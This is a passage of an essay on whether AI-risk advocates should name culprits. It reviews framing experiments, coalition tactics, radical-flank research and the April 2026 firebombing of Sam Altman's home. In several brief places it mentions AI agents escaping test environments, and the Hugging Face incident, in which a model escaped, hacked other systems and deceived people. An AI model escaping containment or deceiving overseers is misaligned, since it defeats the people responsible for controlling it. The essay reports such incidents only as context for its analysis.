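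Aviation regulators call this approach "just culture". European law protects people whose mistakes are reasonable for their training and experience, while "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". An AI lab could use the same rule, which would protect an engineer who reports that agents have escaped because of a setting she got wrong, but not a manager who knew the test environment leaked and ran the agents anyway. Somebody would have to decide which of these had happened, and the no-villains framing usually leaves out that kind of judgement about fault.

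The Danish figures show that people admit more mistakes when they have less to fear. They don't show how much safer flying became as a result, or whether controllers would have resigned if the public had despised them. Pilots and their critics also agree that planes should fly, but Elmore wants lab staff to stop building the technology altogether, and a system for reporting honest mistakes gives them no reason to do that.

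## What the public makes of a story without a culprit

Pause campaigners expect the public to ignore a danger that has no culprit. Ethics critics expect people who hear only about machines to forget the companies that built them. Researchers can test both predictions by giving similar people different texts and comparing their answers. It helps to ask separately whom people hold responsible and which policies they support, because a text can change one without changing the other.

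### Whom people blame when nobody tells them

People who hear a story without a culprit may supply one themselves. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to word their messages, found in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that Americans tend to see technology as objective and helpful. When something goes wrong, they therefore treat it as an exception and blame whoever was using the technology, rarely the company that made it. FrameWorks calls this mindset "Bad actors, not rigged systems". People who think this way want somebody to control the bad users and see less need for the government to regulate the industry.

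The newcomers who misheard Steven Byrnes also assumed that a bad user was to blame. When he tells them that nobody wanted the disaster, he rules out that explanation, which should make rules for companies look more relevant. But his listeners may then blame the machine, or nobody at all, unless he also mentions the company.

The public may not think of the company unprompted. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios based on reported incidents, covering 12 kinds of failure, and assigned people to scenarios at random. Participants widely recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often missed failures that began with developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect and use data. Even so, many wanted companies and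 governments to deal with the risks, along with users and the public. So people can expect a company to fix a problem without noticing what the company did to cause it.

Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different findings. In one, people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm did harm. In the other, American adults gave governments and individuals much more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. Both findings can be true, since blaming someone for an accident is different from wanting them to write the rules.

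### What crash reports show about grammar and blame

The clearest experiment on how wording affects blame is about road deaths. In *Research*, an article for Rutgers University, Hannigan (2021) asks why people say that a car hit a person when they would never say that a hammer did. Ethics critics make much the same complaint about sentences in which an AI system acts alone.

*Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) measured how readers responded to different wordings of a report about a driver hitting a pedestrian. Some changes were tiny, such as adding "by a car" to a sentence that had said only that a pedestrian "was hit and killed" (Rutgers Bloustein School, *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, 2020). Larger changes put the driver at the centre of the report, or described the road and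 mentioned similar crashes.

BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists from a Pittsburgh cycling group, summarises the results. Text that focused on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30 percent. Text that connected the crash with others helped readers think of other causes and increased their support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds.

The experiment is useful evidence because drivers who hit pedestrians seldom mean to, so the report could focus on the driver without accusing anybody of malice. It also suggests that blame and support for policy depend on different parts of a story, since BikePGH says the focus on the driver shifted blame while the wider context raised support for safer roads. An advocate who mainly wants a new law might therefore gain more by describing a pattern across the industry than by naming one executive.

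The comparison is imperfect because readers of a crash report can blame either of two people, the driver or the pedestrian, while readers of a story about AI can blame a machine or a company. When a writer stops describing the machine as the culprit, readers might blame the company more, or they might conclude that nobody was at fault.

### When the machine is the subject of the sentence

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the ethics critics' claim about language. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans online and analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered similar questions before and after reading a packet of articles about AI.

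Two groups read neutral explanations of large language models, and two read neutral explanations of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. On each topic, one group's text described AI in human terms and the other's used plainer language. For example, the text in human terms said of recommendation systems, "They power your everyday experiences on the Internet", while the plainer text said that "companies use them to strongly influence" what people buy, hear and watch. So the plainer text roughly followed Bender and Inie's advice, and in places it made companies the subject of the sentence.

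Hou and colleagues described cases in which someone's use of AI had led to harm, and asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one mild case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours and the customer arrives to find the place closed.

The human-like language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With the two topics combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures, including the developer's responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other.

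A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. They came away with a darker view of what AI does to society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). But they ranked developers much as before, and the data were about three times more probable if their view of developers had not changed than if it had. This modest evidence from a small group suggests that a text can frighten people about AI without changing whom they hold responsible.

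Ethics critics can still defend their claim. Hou and colleagues had people judge cases unrelated to the articles they had just read, so the study tested whether the language of one text affects judgements about a later harm. Goddard and colleagues changed the description of the crash that readers then judged, which is closer to what happens when a newspaper says that rogue agents attacked a company. A ranking of three is also a crude measure, because someone who puts the developer first both times may have become much angrier in between. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of reading. But their results are evidence against the claim that a single article about AI that "thinks" makes readers excuse its developers.

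### Unintended harm, with and without the powerful

The FrameWorks Institute came close to testing the no-villains framing, apparently without meaning to. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which it describes in a methods supplement. Each person either read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. The messages were about what AI is and how it repeats society's prejudices, not about extinction.

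Two messages in the last experiment compared AI to an echo and called the resulting harm unintentional. The first said that society is biased and that AI results echo those biases. The second said that the powerful have lots of control and everyone else has very little, and that AI echoes the interests of people in power. FrameWorks then measured how strongly people agreed that biased generative AI causes harm. Readers of the first message scored 1.75 percent higher than people who had read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers of the second scored 6.5 percent higher, which was statistically significant.

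This suggests that a speaker who calls a harm unintended can make more of an impression by also saying who holds power. However, FrameWorks compared each message with no message, and didn't report testing the two echo messages against each other. The experiment tried 14 messages on 3,379 people, or about 225 per message if the groups were equal in size. With that many messages and many questions about each, a few results would pass the test by chance. FrameWorks also wrote a similar pair of messages that likened AI to an amplifier, but its published graphs don't show how those two compared.

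The question also doesn't measure blame, since people can agree that biased AI causes harm without blaming a company. FrameWorks asked about policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI harms them, and tested a message about a "rigged" system that puts corporate profits first. But it published effects only on beliefs, such as whether AI is biased or needs humans to function.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, nevertheless claims that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. According to the fuller report, this claim rests on interviews in which people talked about AI before and after reading a message. FrameWorks interviewed 50 people over Zoom for the relevant round in August 2024. After reading about power, people suggested remedies such as openness about data and better regulation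 of the industry. This shows that the message can bring regulation to mind, but it is much weaker evidence of increased support than an experiment with a comparison group would be. The survey data are also old, because the last experiment ended about four months after ChatGPT's release.

The guide's advice suits neither side in the dispute, because it tells campaigners not to describe bias as accidental or dwell on the intentions or prejudices of individual programmers. Anyone worried about extinction should be careful about borrowing it, because FrameWorks treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and counts it as a success when that fear fades. Some people in its interviews and focus groups had said that AI might one day take over, and seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious. MIRI would call that a bad reason to be reassured, because its argument doesn't require an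 AI to be conscious or have feelings.

### What makes people believe in a catastrophe

Naming a culprit for a catastrophe achieves little if listeners don't believe the catastrophe could happen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) shows how quickly that belief can change. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

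In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the details of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to conservatives as well as liberals.

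In the outline that Engagious published, an OpenAI model escapes its test environment, hacks others and deceives people. Heidy Khlaaf thought this way of telling the story was convenient for OpenAI. Yet after hearing about present problems and future risks, conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, so a story about an escaping machine doesn't have to excuse the industry. The script also said that regulation was needed because the leading companies weren't taking safety seriously. Participants heard both messages in the same session, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

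Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Between the rounds, it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident was probably the most important change, since participants talked about it, but focus groups can't show how large its effect was.

In another July result, which may matter more to campaigners, participants supported six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures much better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. If these findings hold more widely, arguments about how to describe a catastrophe will have little effect on support for these measures.

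Nine months earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had concluded that campaigners should talk less about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

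Because this method forces people to choose, it produces a clear ranking. But it can't show whether the last-place message is unpersuasive, since one has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people. Nobody was asked to judge a message on its own, and there was no control group to show what people would have done without the messages. Each theme's average also depends heavily on just three sentences. One about a chatbot that "was a good therapist" until it made its user doubt reality pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

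Trippenbach and colleagues expected concrete cases to work better than abstract ones, and the focus group results support that. But the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a concrete case of losing control of AI, which they didn't have in October 2025, so a message about extinction might do better now. The test also can't show whether naming a culprit makes a message more effective, because the themes differed in subject and not in whether they named one.

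Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 42 percent didn't believe AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent believed they did. Many listeners will therefore doubt a speaker who says that developers mean well. The speaker could avoid some of this doubt by saying only that developers don't want a catastrophe, which people can believe even about a company they distrust.

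### Does fear of extinction make people forget other harms?

Swoboda and colleagues mostly used trends and counterexamples to dispute the charge that extinction talk distracts people. Hoes and Gilardi tested that charge in three experiments on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

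Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was, and how much it would matter.

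Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 points in June. They didn't consistently make people care less about immediate harms. In February, people who had read about extinction also rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The best evidence that the headlines distract people came from the May experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger June experiment didn't replicate it. In June, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

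The ethics critics could reply that they are worried about politicians, journalists and funders, whose time and money are more limited than a reader's concern. Reading five headlines also isn't the same as following the news for three years. But the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They don't test the complaint that a story about extinction leaves out the companies, since Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of harm and didn't ask whose fault it was.

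### Billionaires and trusted companies

*UK Compass* contains the most encouraging result for campaigners who want to name a culprit. The report draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,911 British adults (an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting), which the research organisations Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights conducted in December 2025. Only one of the frames it tested appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing populist Reform UK. It presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative.

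Many people already believed that AI would mainly benefit the rich. When a focus group discussed who would gain, a participant called Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." In the survey, 68 percent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10 percent thought it would benefit working-class or middle-class people.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US worries that naming culprits could make AI a partisan issue, and this result suggests that it doesn't have to, at least in Britain. But people were choosing between reining in billionaires and a case for business, with no option for regulation without a culprit. Some Reform voters may have chosen the billionaire frame because it was the only option that included regulation. Blaming billionaires for having too much power is also different from blaming a lab for a dangerous decision.

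The same research tested five policy messages by having people rate from moment to moment how persuasive each was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages all named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a concrete plan did well at first, but lost their appeal on reflection and divided people by party. These results fit the case for naming culprits but can't establish it, because the best messages had all three features and five messages are too few to separate their effects. People may have liked the remedy and cared little about the actor. The actor in a policy message may also be a government that has failed to act, which is not the culprit pause campaigners usually have in mind.

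Critics might also worry that a friendly description of the labs makes people trust them, and that people who trust them won't want to restrain them. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report findings that fit the second worry. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government more, or saw greater risks in AI, were more inclined to support these restrictions.

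These are correlations, so they can't show that trust lowers support. The influence could run the other way, if people who dislike regulation look for reasons to think well of the companies it would restrict. Something else could also produce both attitudes. Someone who believes that markets usually solve problems, for example, will probably trust companies and oppose bans, whatever advocates say about Anthropic. Bullock and colleagues can adjust for the differences they measured, but not for those they didn't. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read, which spreads those who like markets roughly evenly across the groups.

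Even if trust in companies does lower support for restrictions, the survey can't show that a friendly framing creates trust, because no respondent read one. Saying that decent people may accidentally kill everyone could increase trust in those people while making AI seem much more dangerous. Respondents who trusted companies tended to support restrictions less, but those who saw AI as dangerous tended to support them more, so the framing could raise or lower support.

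### The experiment that would settle more of this

None of these studies isolated the effect of the no-villains framing. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same account of an AI disaster and tell only one group that the developers meant well. The two echo messages are the closest comparison involving AI, but both called the harm unintentional, so they can't show what difference that word made. The closest evidence on responsibility comes from the crash reports, which were about cars.

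A better experiment would separately vary whether the text says the company had good intentions and whether it mentions a decision the company made. It could use the invented case of the failed power grid. Every group would read the same account of the closed alarms, the grid failure and the deaths, and only the text after that would differ.

| | No company decision named | Company decision named |
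|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about intentions** | (no further detail) | "The chief executive had cut safety testing from ten weeks to four." |
| **Good intentions stated** | "The company had wanted to make the grid more reliable." | "The company had wanted to make the grid more reliable. The chief executive had cut safety testing from ten weeks to four." |

The version that mentions good intentions but no decision is the no-villains framing. The version that mentions both is the account Krueger and the lawyers would give. To keep the texts the same length, researchers would replace each omitted mention with a dull sentence, such as one giving the month the company released the model.

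Afterwards, people would rate separately how much they blamed the model, the company, the chief executive, the utilities and the government. Unlike a ranking, this would let someone blame the company more without blaming the model less. They would also say whether they believed the sentence about good intentions, since many might not.

In *UK Compass*, 85 percent of people already wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, which leaves little room for any message to raise support. The policy question would be better if it asked about a measure that divides people about evenly, perhaps a rule that lets a regulator delay any new model for a year. Expressing support in a survey also takes little effort, so researchers should offer people a real petition and ask the questions again a month later.

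If the ethics critics are right, naming the decision will shift blame from the model to the company, and readers of the no-villains version will blame the company least. If the pause campaigners are right, naming the decision will also increase support for the rule and lead more people to sign the petition. Defenders of the framing would welcome a finding that the sentence about good intentions did not reduce support. They could also accept a finding that it made readers blame the company slightly less without changing their views on policy.

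Such an experiment has to be large, because one sentence is unlikely to change many minds. Suppose that 50 percent of the people who read one version support the rule, and that another version would raise this to 55 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance (called the power) of detecting one that does. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

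n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. With support levels of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group. To compare any two of four versions, researchers would need about 6,240 people in total.

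Hou and colleagues compared 366 people who read human-like language with 352 who read plainer text. With groups of that size, a yes-or-no question like this one would reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more.

It would be harder to test whether good intentions cancel the effect of naming a decision. Suppose that mentioning the shortened tests raised support by five points when readers were told nothing about the company's intentions, but had no effect when they were told it meant well. To detect that, researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. They would need about 3,130 people for each of the four versions, or roughly 12,500 altogether, somewhat more than the 10,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

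One story about a power grid couldn't show how people would respond to a story about extinction, because readers would be judging deaths that had already happened. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a warning about a future catastrophe that names the decision to keep building a system despite the known risk. To test Geoffrey Miller's view, they would also need a fifth version that calls the chief executive evil.

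## Can one coalition hold insiders and their accusers?

How a coalition describes the labs affects who will join it. An engineer at Anthropic, a lawyer suing over a hiring algorithm, a protester outside OpenAI and a parent worried about chatbots might all support the same law, but language that appeals to one can put off another.

### What each group brings

| Group | What it can contribute | Language likely to put it off |
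|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Knowledge of unreleased systems and internal decisions; the option of refusing to work | Calling staff evil or comparing them to war criminals |
| Ethics critics | Documented cases of present harm; experience with workers, courts and regulators | Describing AI as a mind; warning of extinction without mentioning companies |
| Pause campaigners | Protests, volunteers and pressure on politicians | Praising some labs as the responsible ones |
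| The wider public | Votes, spending and sheer numbers | Jargon, and disasters that seem remote from daily life |

Lab staff and ethics critics have evidence that politicians need, but both groups are small, and pause campaigners haven't yet drawn large crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026, Stop the AI Race, that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men. Yet the wider public is also unhappy with AI. The article cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

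Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks campaigns should centre on the people AI has already hurt, because they will fight hardest. Transformer's examples are new graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by faked sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. Few of them belong to the AI safety community. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, wants to recruit people through their concerns about children, jobs and data centres, which he calls "side roads" to the same destination.

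Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects that if a movement takes up everyone's complaints about AI, legislators will drop extinction first. He also thinks a badly run mass movement could ruin safety advocates' main assets, which are their experts' credibility and a vague public preference for regulation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that the two sides can't even agree about how much data centres' water use matters. The reply to Leicht is that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so the issue may have to be combined with others to get onto the agenda at all.

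Who is right probably depends on what the coalition asks for. A limit on new data centres would slow the labs whatever reasons people had for supporting it, while age checks for chatbots would do nothing about a superintelligence.

### Do present and future harms share a cause?

Since 2023, some people who worry about extinction have argued that they and the ethics critics face the same opponent, a handful of companies that can make decisions affecting everyone with hardly any oversight. They blame this lack of accountability for both today's biased software and the race to build superintelligence. They argue that both problems require restraining the same companies, so it matters little politically whether current models are "stochastic parrots" or close to superhuman. Ethics critics would contribute their analysis of corporate power and their skill at deflating hype, while people worried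 about extinction would contribute urgency and an interest in controlling research before there is a product to regulate. Supporters point to solar geoengineering (schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight), which much smaller coalitions have held back for at least a decade.

McCoy similarly argues that the protests that matter will be about "symptoms" such as lost jobs and surveillance, and that the underlying problem is a group of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

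People sympathetic to such a coalition have raised several objections. Someone who thinks AI is only a parrot should expect much smaller harms, which its benefits might outweigh, and so may not want to stop it. Two groups can agree that companies should test their models and then fight about which tests. Coalition members may also stop saying what they believe because their allies would find it weird. Supporters answer that they want an alliance for particular political fights, not a merger, and that each group can keep running its own tests. They have more trouble answering the objection that the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a national priority.

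Concentrated power also can't explain every catastrophe people fear. On MIRI's account, even a public laboratory with excellent oversight would kill everyone if it built a superintelligence with present methods. Andrew Critch describes a slower extinction that results from many obedient systems interacting, and it could happen even if power were spread quite widely. In either case, curbing the companies would help only if it also slowed their AI development.

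This coalition would also have a culprit, because it unites ethics critics and pause campaigners against the labs. A lab employee could therefore join as a dissenter or whistleblower, but hardly as a supporter of the company.

However, people can support the same bill without agreeing on a cause. Gebru and her co-authors asked for disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf wants compulsory independent audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a law on reporting breaches. More than a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". A law that made companies report incidents and admit outside auditors might therefore win support from nearly all of them. Agreement would probably end when pause campaigners asked for a halt.

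### Some condemn, others negotiate

If no single message suits everyone, different groups could take different roles. Protesters would condemn the companies while other groups negotiated with them. The protests might make the companies more willing to negotiate with the calmer groups.

Something like this has already developed without much planning. PauseAI protests within the law. Two people formerly involved in it founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted civil disobedience. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Holly Elmore's version of the split: "I kicked them out." The Future of Life Institute, which grades the labs on safety, is PauseAI's largest single funder.

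Campaigners say the roles interfere with each other. One supporter of hostile social media channels described an argument with a friend who preferred working with the companies. Both accepted that protests and hostile channels make it harder for safety researchers to cooperate with labs. They disagreed about whether anyone could alert the public without attacking companies or naming their chief executives. The supporter thought hostility was almost required because popular ideas tend to have an enemy, and cited an answer from ChatGPT as evidence.

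A division of roles also works badly if the people who condemn the labs attack the people who negotiate with them. Geoffrey Miller wants to stigmatise safety researchers at the labs, and Elmore called Joe Carlsmith a sellout, although companies would listen most readily to people like Carlsmith and those researchers. On the other side, Leicht complains that a popular campaign exposes reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

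Coordination is awkward too. A company that discovers a negotiator is secretly directing the protests has good reason to feel deceived, but if nobody coordinates, protesters may demand things that would wreck a deal. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement coped with very different tactics because everyone in it wanted to slow the warming. Transformer finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence. Rogers isn't sure that groups concerned with AI could ever agree on a single goal, but she suggests it might be possible if they met regularly to look for one. *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, similarly suggests that radical and moderate groups both benefit when they draw attention to the same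 grievances.

Coalition members who think the labs are reckless can protest, and those who think the labs are persuadable can talk to them, without anyone having to pretend. This arrangement becomes dishonest only when a negotiator hides an opinion to stay in the talks.

### What radicals do for moderates

The case for dividing roles relies on the radical flank effect, the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, and found that moderate groups gained outside money as radical activity grew. But much else changed in those years, and donors may have been responding to that.

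Experiments can isolate the effect that radicals have on support for moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 people in total. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the description of another group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the other group was radical, apparently because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced this effect, but radical demands did not.

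The best field evidence comes from Britain, where Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the same people before and after the disruption. The researchers' summary, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, gives a sample of 1,415. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more, and chance would rarely produce links that strong (p = 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification). However, the United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. People who started following climate news that month would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

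Another experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such effect. Compared with a control group, people who read about protesters blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure were less supportive of the protesters, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests reduced support further, and a moderate climate group did not gain support.

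Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports results that fall between these two. Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement, though samples of that size could easily be too small to detect a slight loss.

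So extreme tactics tend to hurt the campaigners who use them, and researchers disagree about whether they help moderates. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, a combination that did not help moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Stop the AI Race was closer to the reverse, since it asked only that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had earlier gone on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. A hunger strike is confrontational but does not block roads, and none of these studies tested one.

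The British public has also known Friends of the Earth for decades. Few people could name a moderate AI safety organisation, so the public may have no moderate group to prefer. Rogers's own example is encouraging. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, made itself unpopular and declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with putting home insulation in the news, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Those moderate groups had a specific remedy ready, and AI groups would need one too.

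Two gaps matter more for the dispute over villains. These studies varied what protesters did, such as blocking a road, but none tested the effect of calling an executive evil. They also measured what the public thought of moderate groups, not how companies treated them. A company might respond to the same protest by refusing to talk to anyone from the movement.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

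Rogers adds that violence can bring a whole movement down. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the fullest account of the evidence. It says that at about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

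He was also carrying a three-part document that the FBI believes he wrote. In the first part he said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

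The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that the man travelled to California to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The man's lawyer, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. If convicted of the state charges, he could be sentenced to between 19 years and life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Ward attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". His parents said that he had never harmed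 anyone and had recently become unwell.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence wasn't then asking for this. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes no reply from prosecutors to Ward's claim that the suspect had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

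If the document is his, he feared extinction. That doesn't establish how much of what he did came from that fear and how much from illness, or where he got the ideas. By July no court had ruled on any of this.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It said Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had also joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was firmly told that it would. Thousands of people join open forums like these, so his presence there is not evidence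 that either group influenced him.

### Was rhetoric to blame?

Within two days, supporters of the industry were blaming people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Others replied that AI executives had issued the same warnings.

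Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, made the argument in more detail to Goldman. She said Elmore had never advocated violence, but she thought constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody told them to hurt anyone. She pointed to an earlier warning sign in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces Stop AI's statement from the time, in which the group said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted security at the major AI companies.

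According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), Altman instead suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published earlier that week, might have played a part. Moreno-Gama had probably planned his trip before the profile came out, since Maxwell writes that he checked into his San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the Monday of that week. Local News Matters quotes Altman's call to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though Altman also wrote that fear of AI was justified.

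Weiss-Blatt and Altman were blaming different things, and the no-villains framing would address only one of them. An advocate who leaves out villains no longer attacks Altman's character but still tells people that they may all die. Someone who believes that may conclude that violence would save lives, even if the executives are decent. But people can also be angry at an executive without fearing extinction. Transformer compares the jokes and offers of bail money that appeared online after the attack with the fan following of Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers", though police had not announced a motive.

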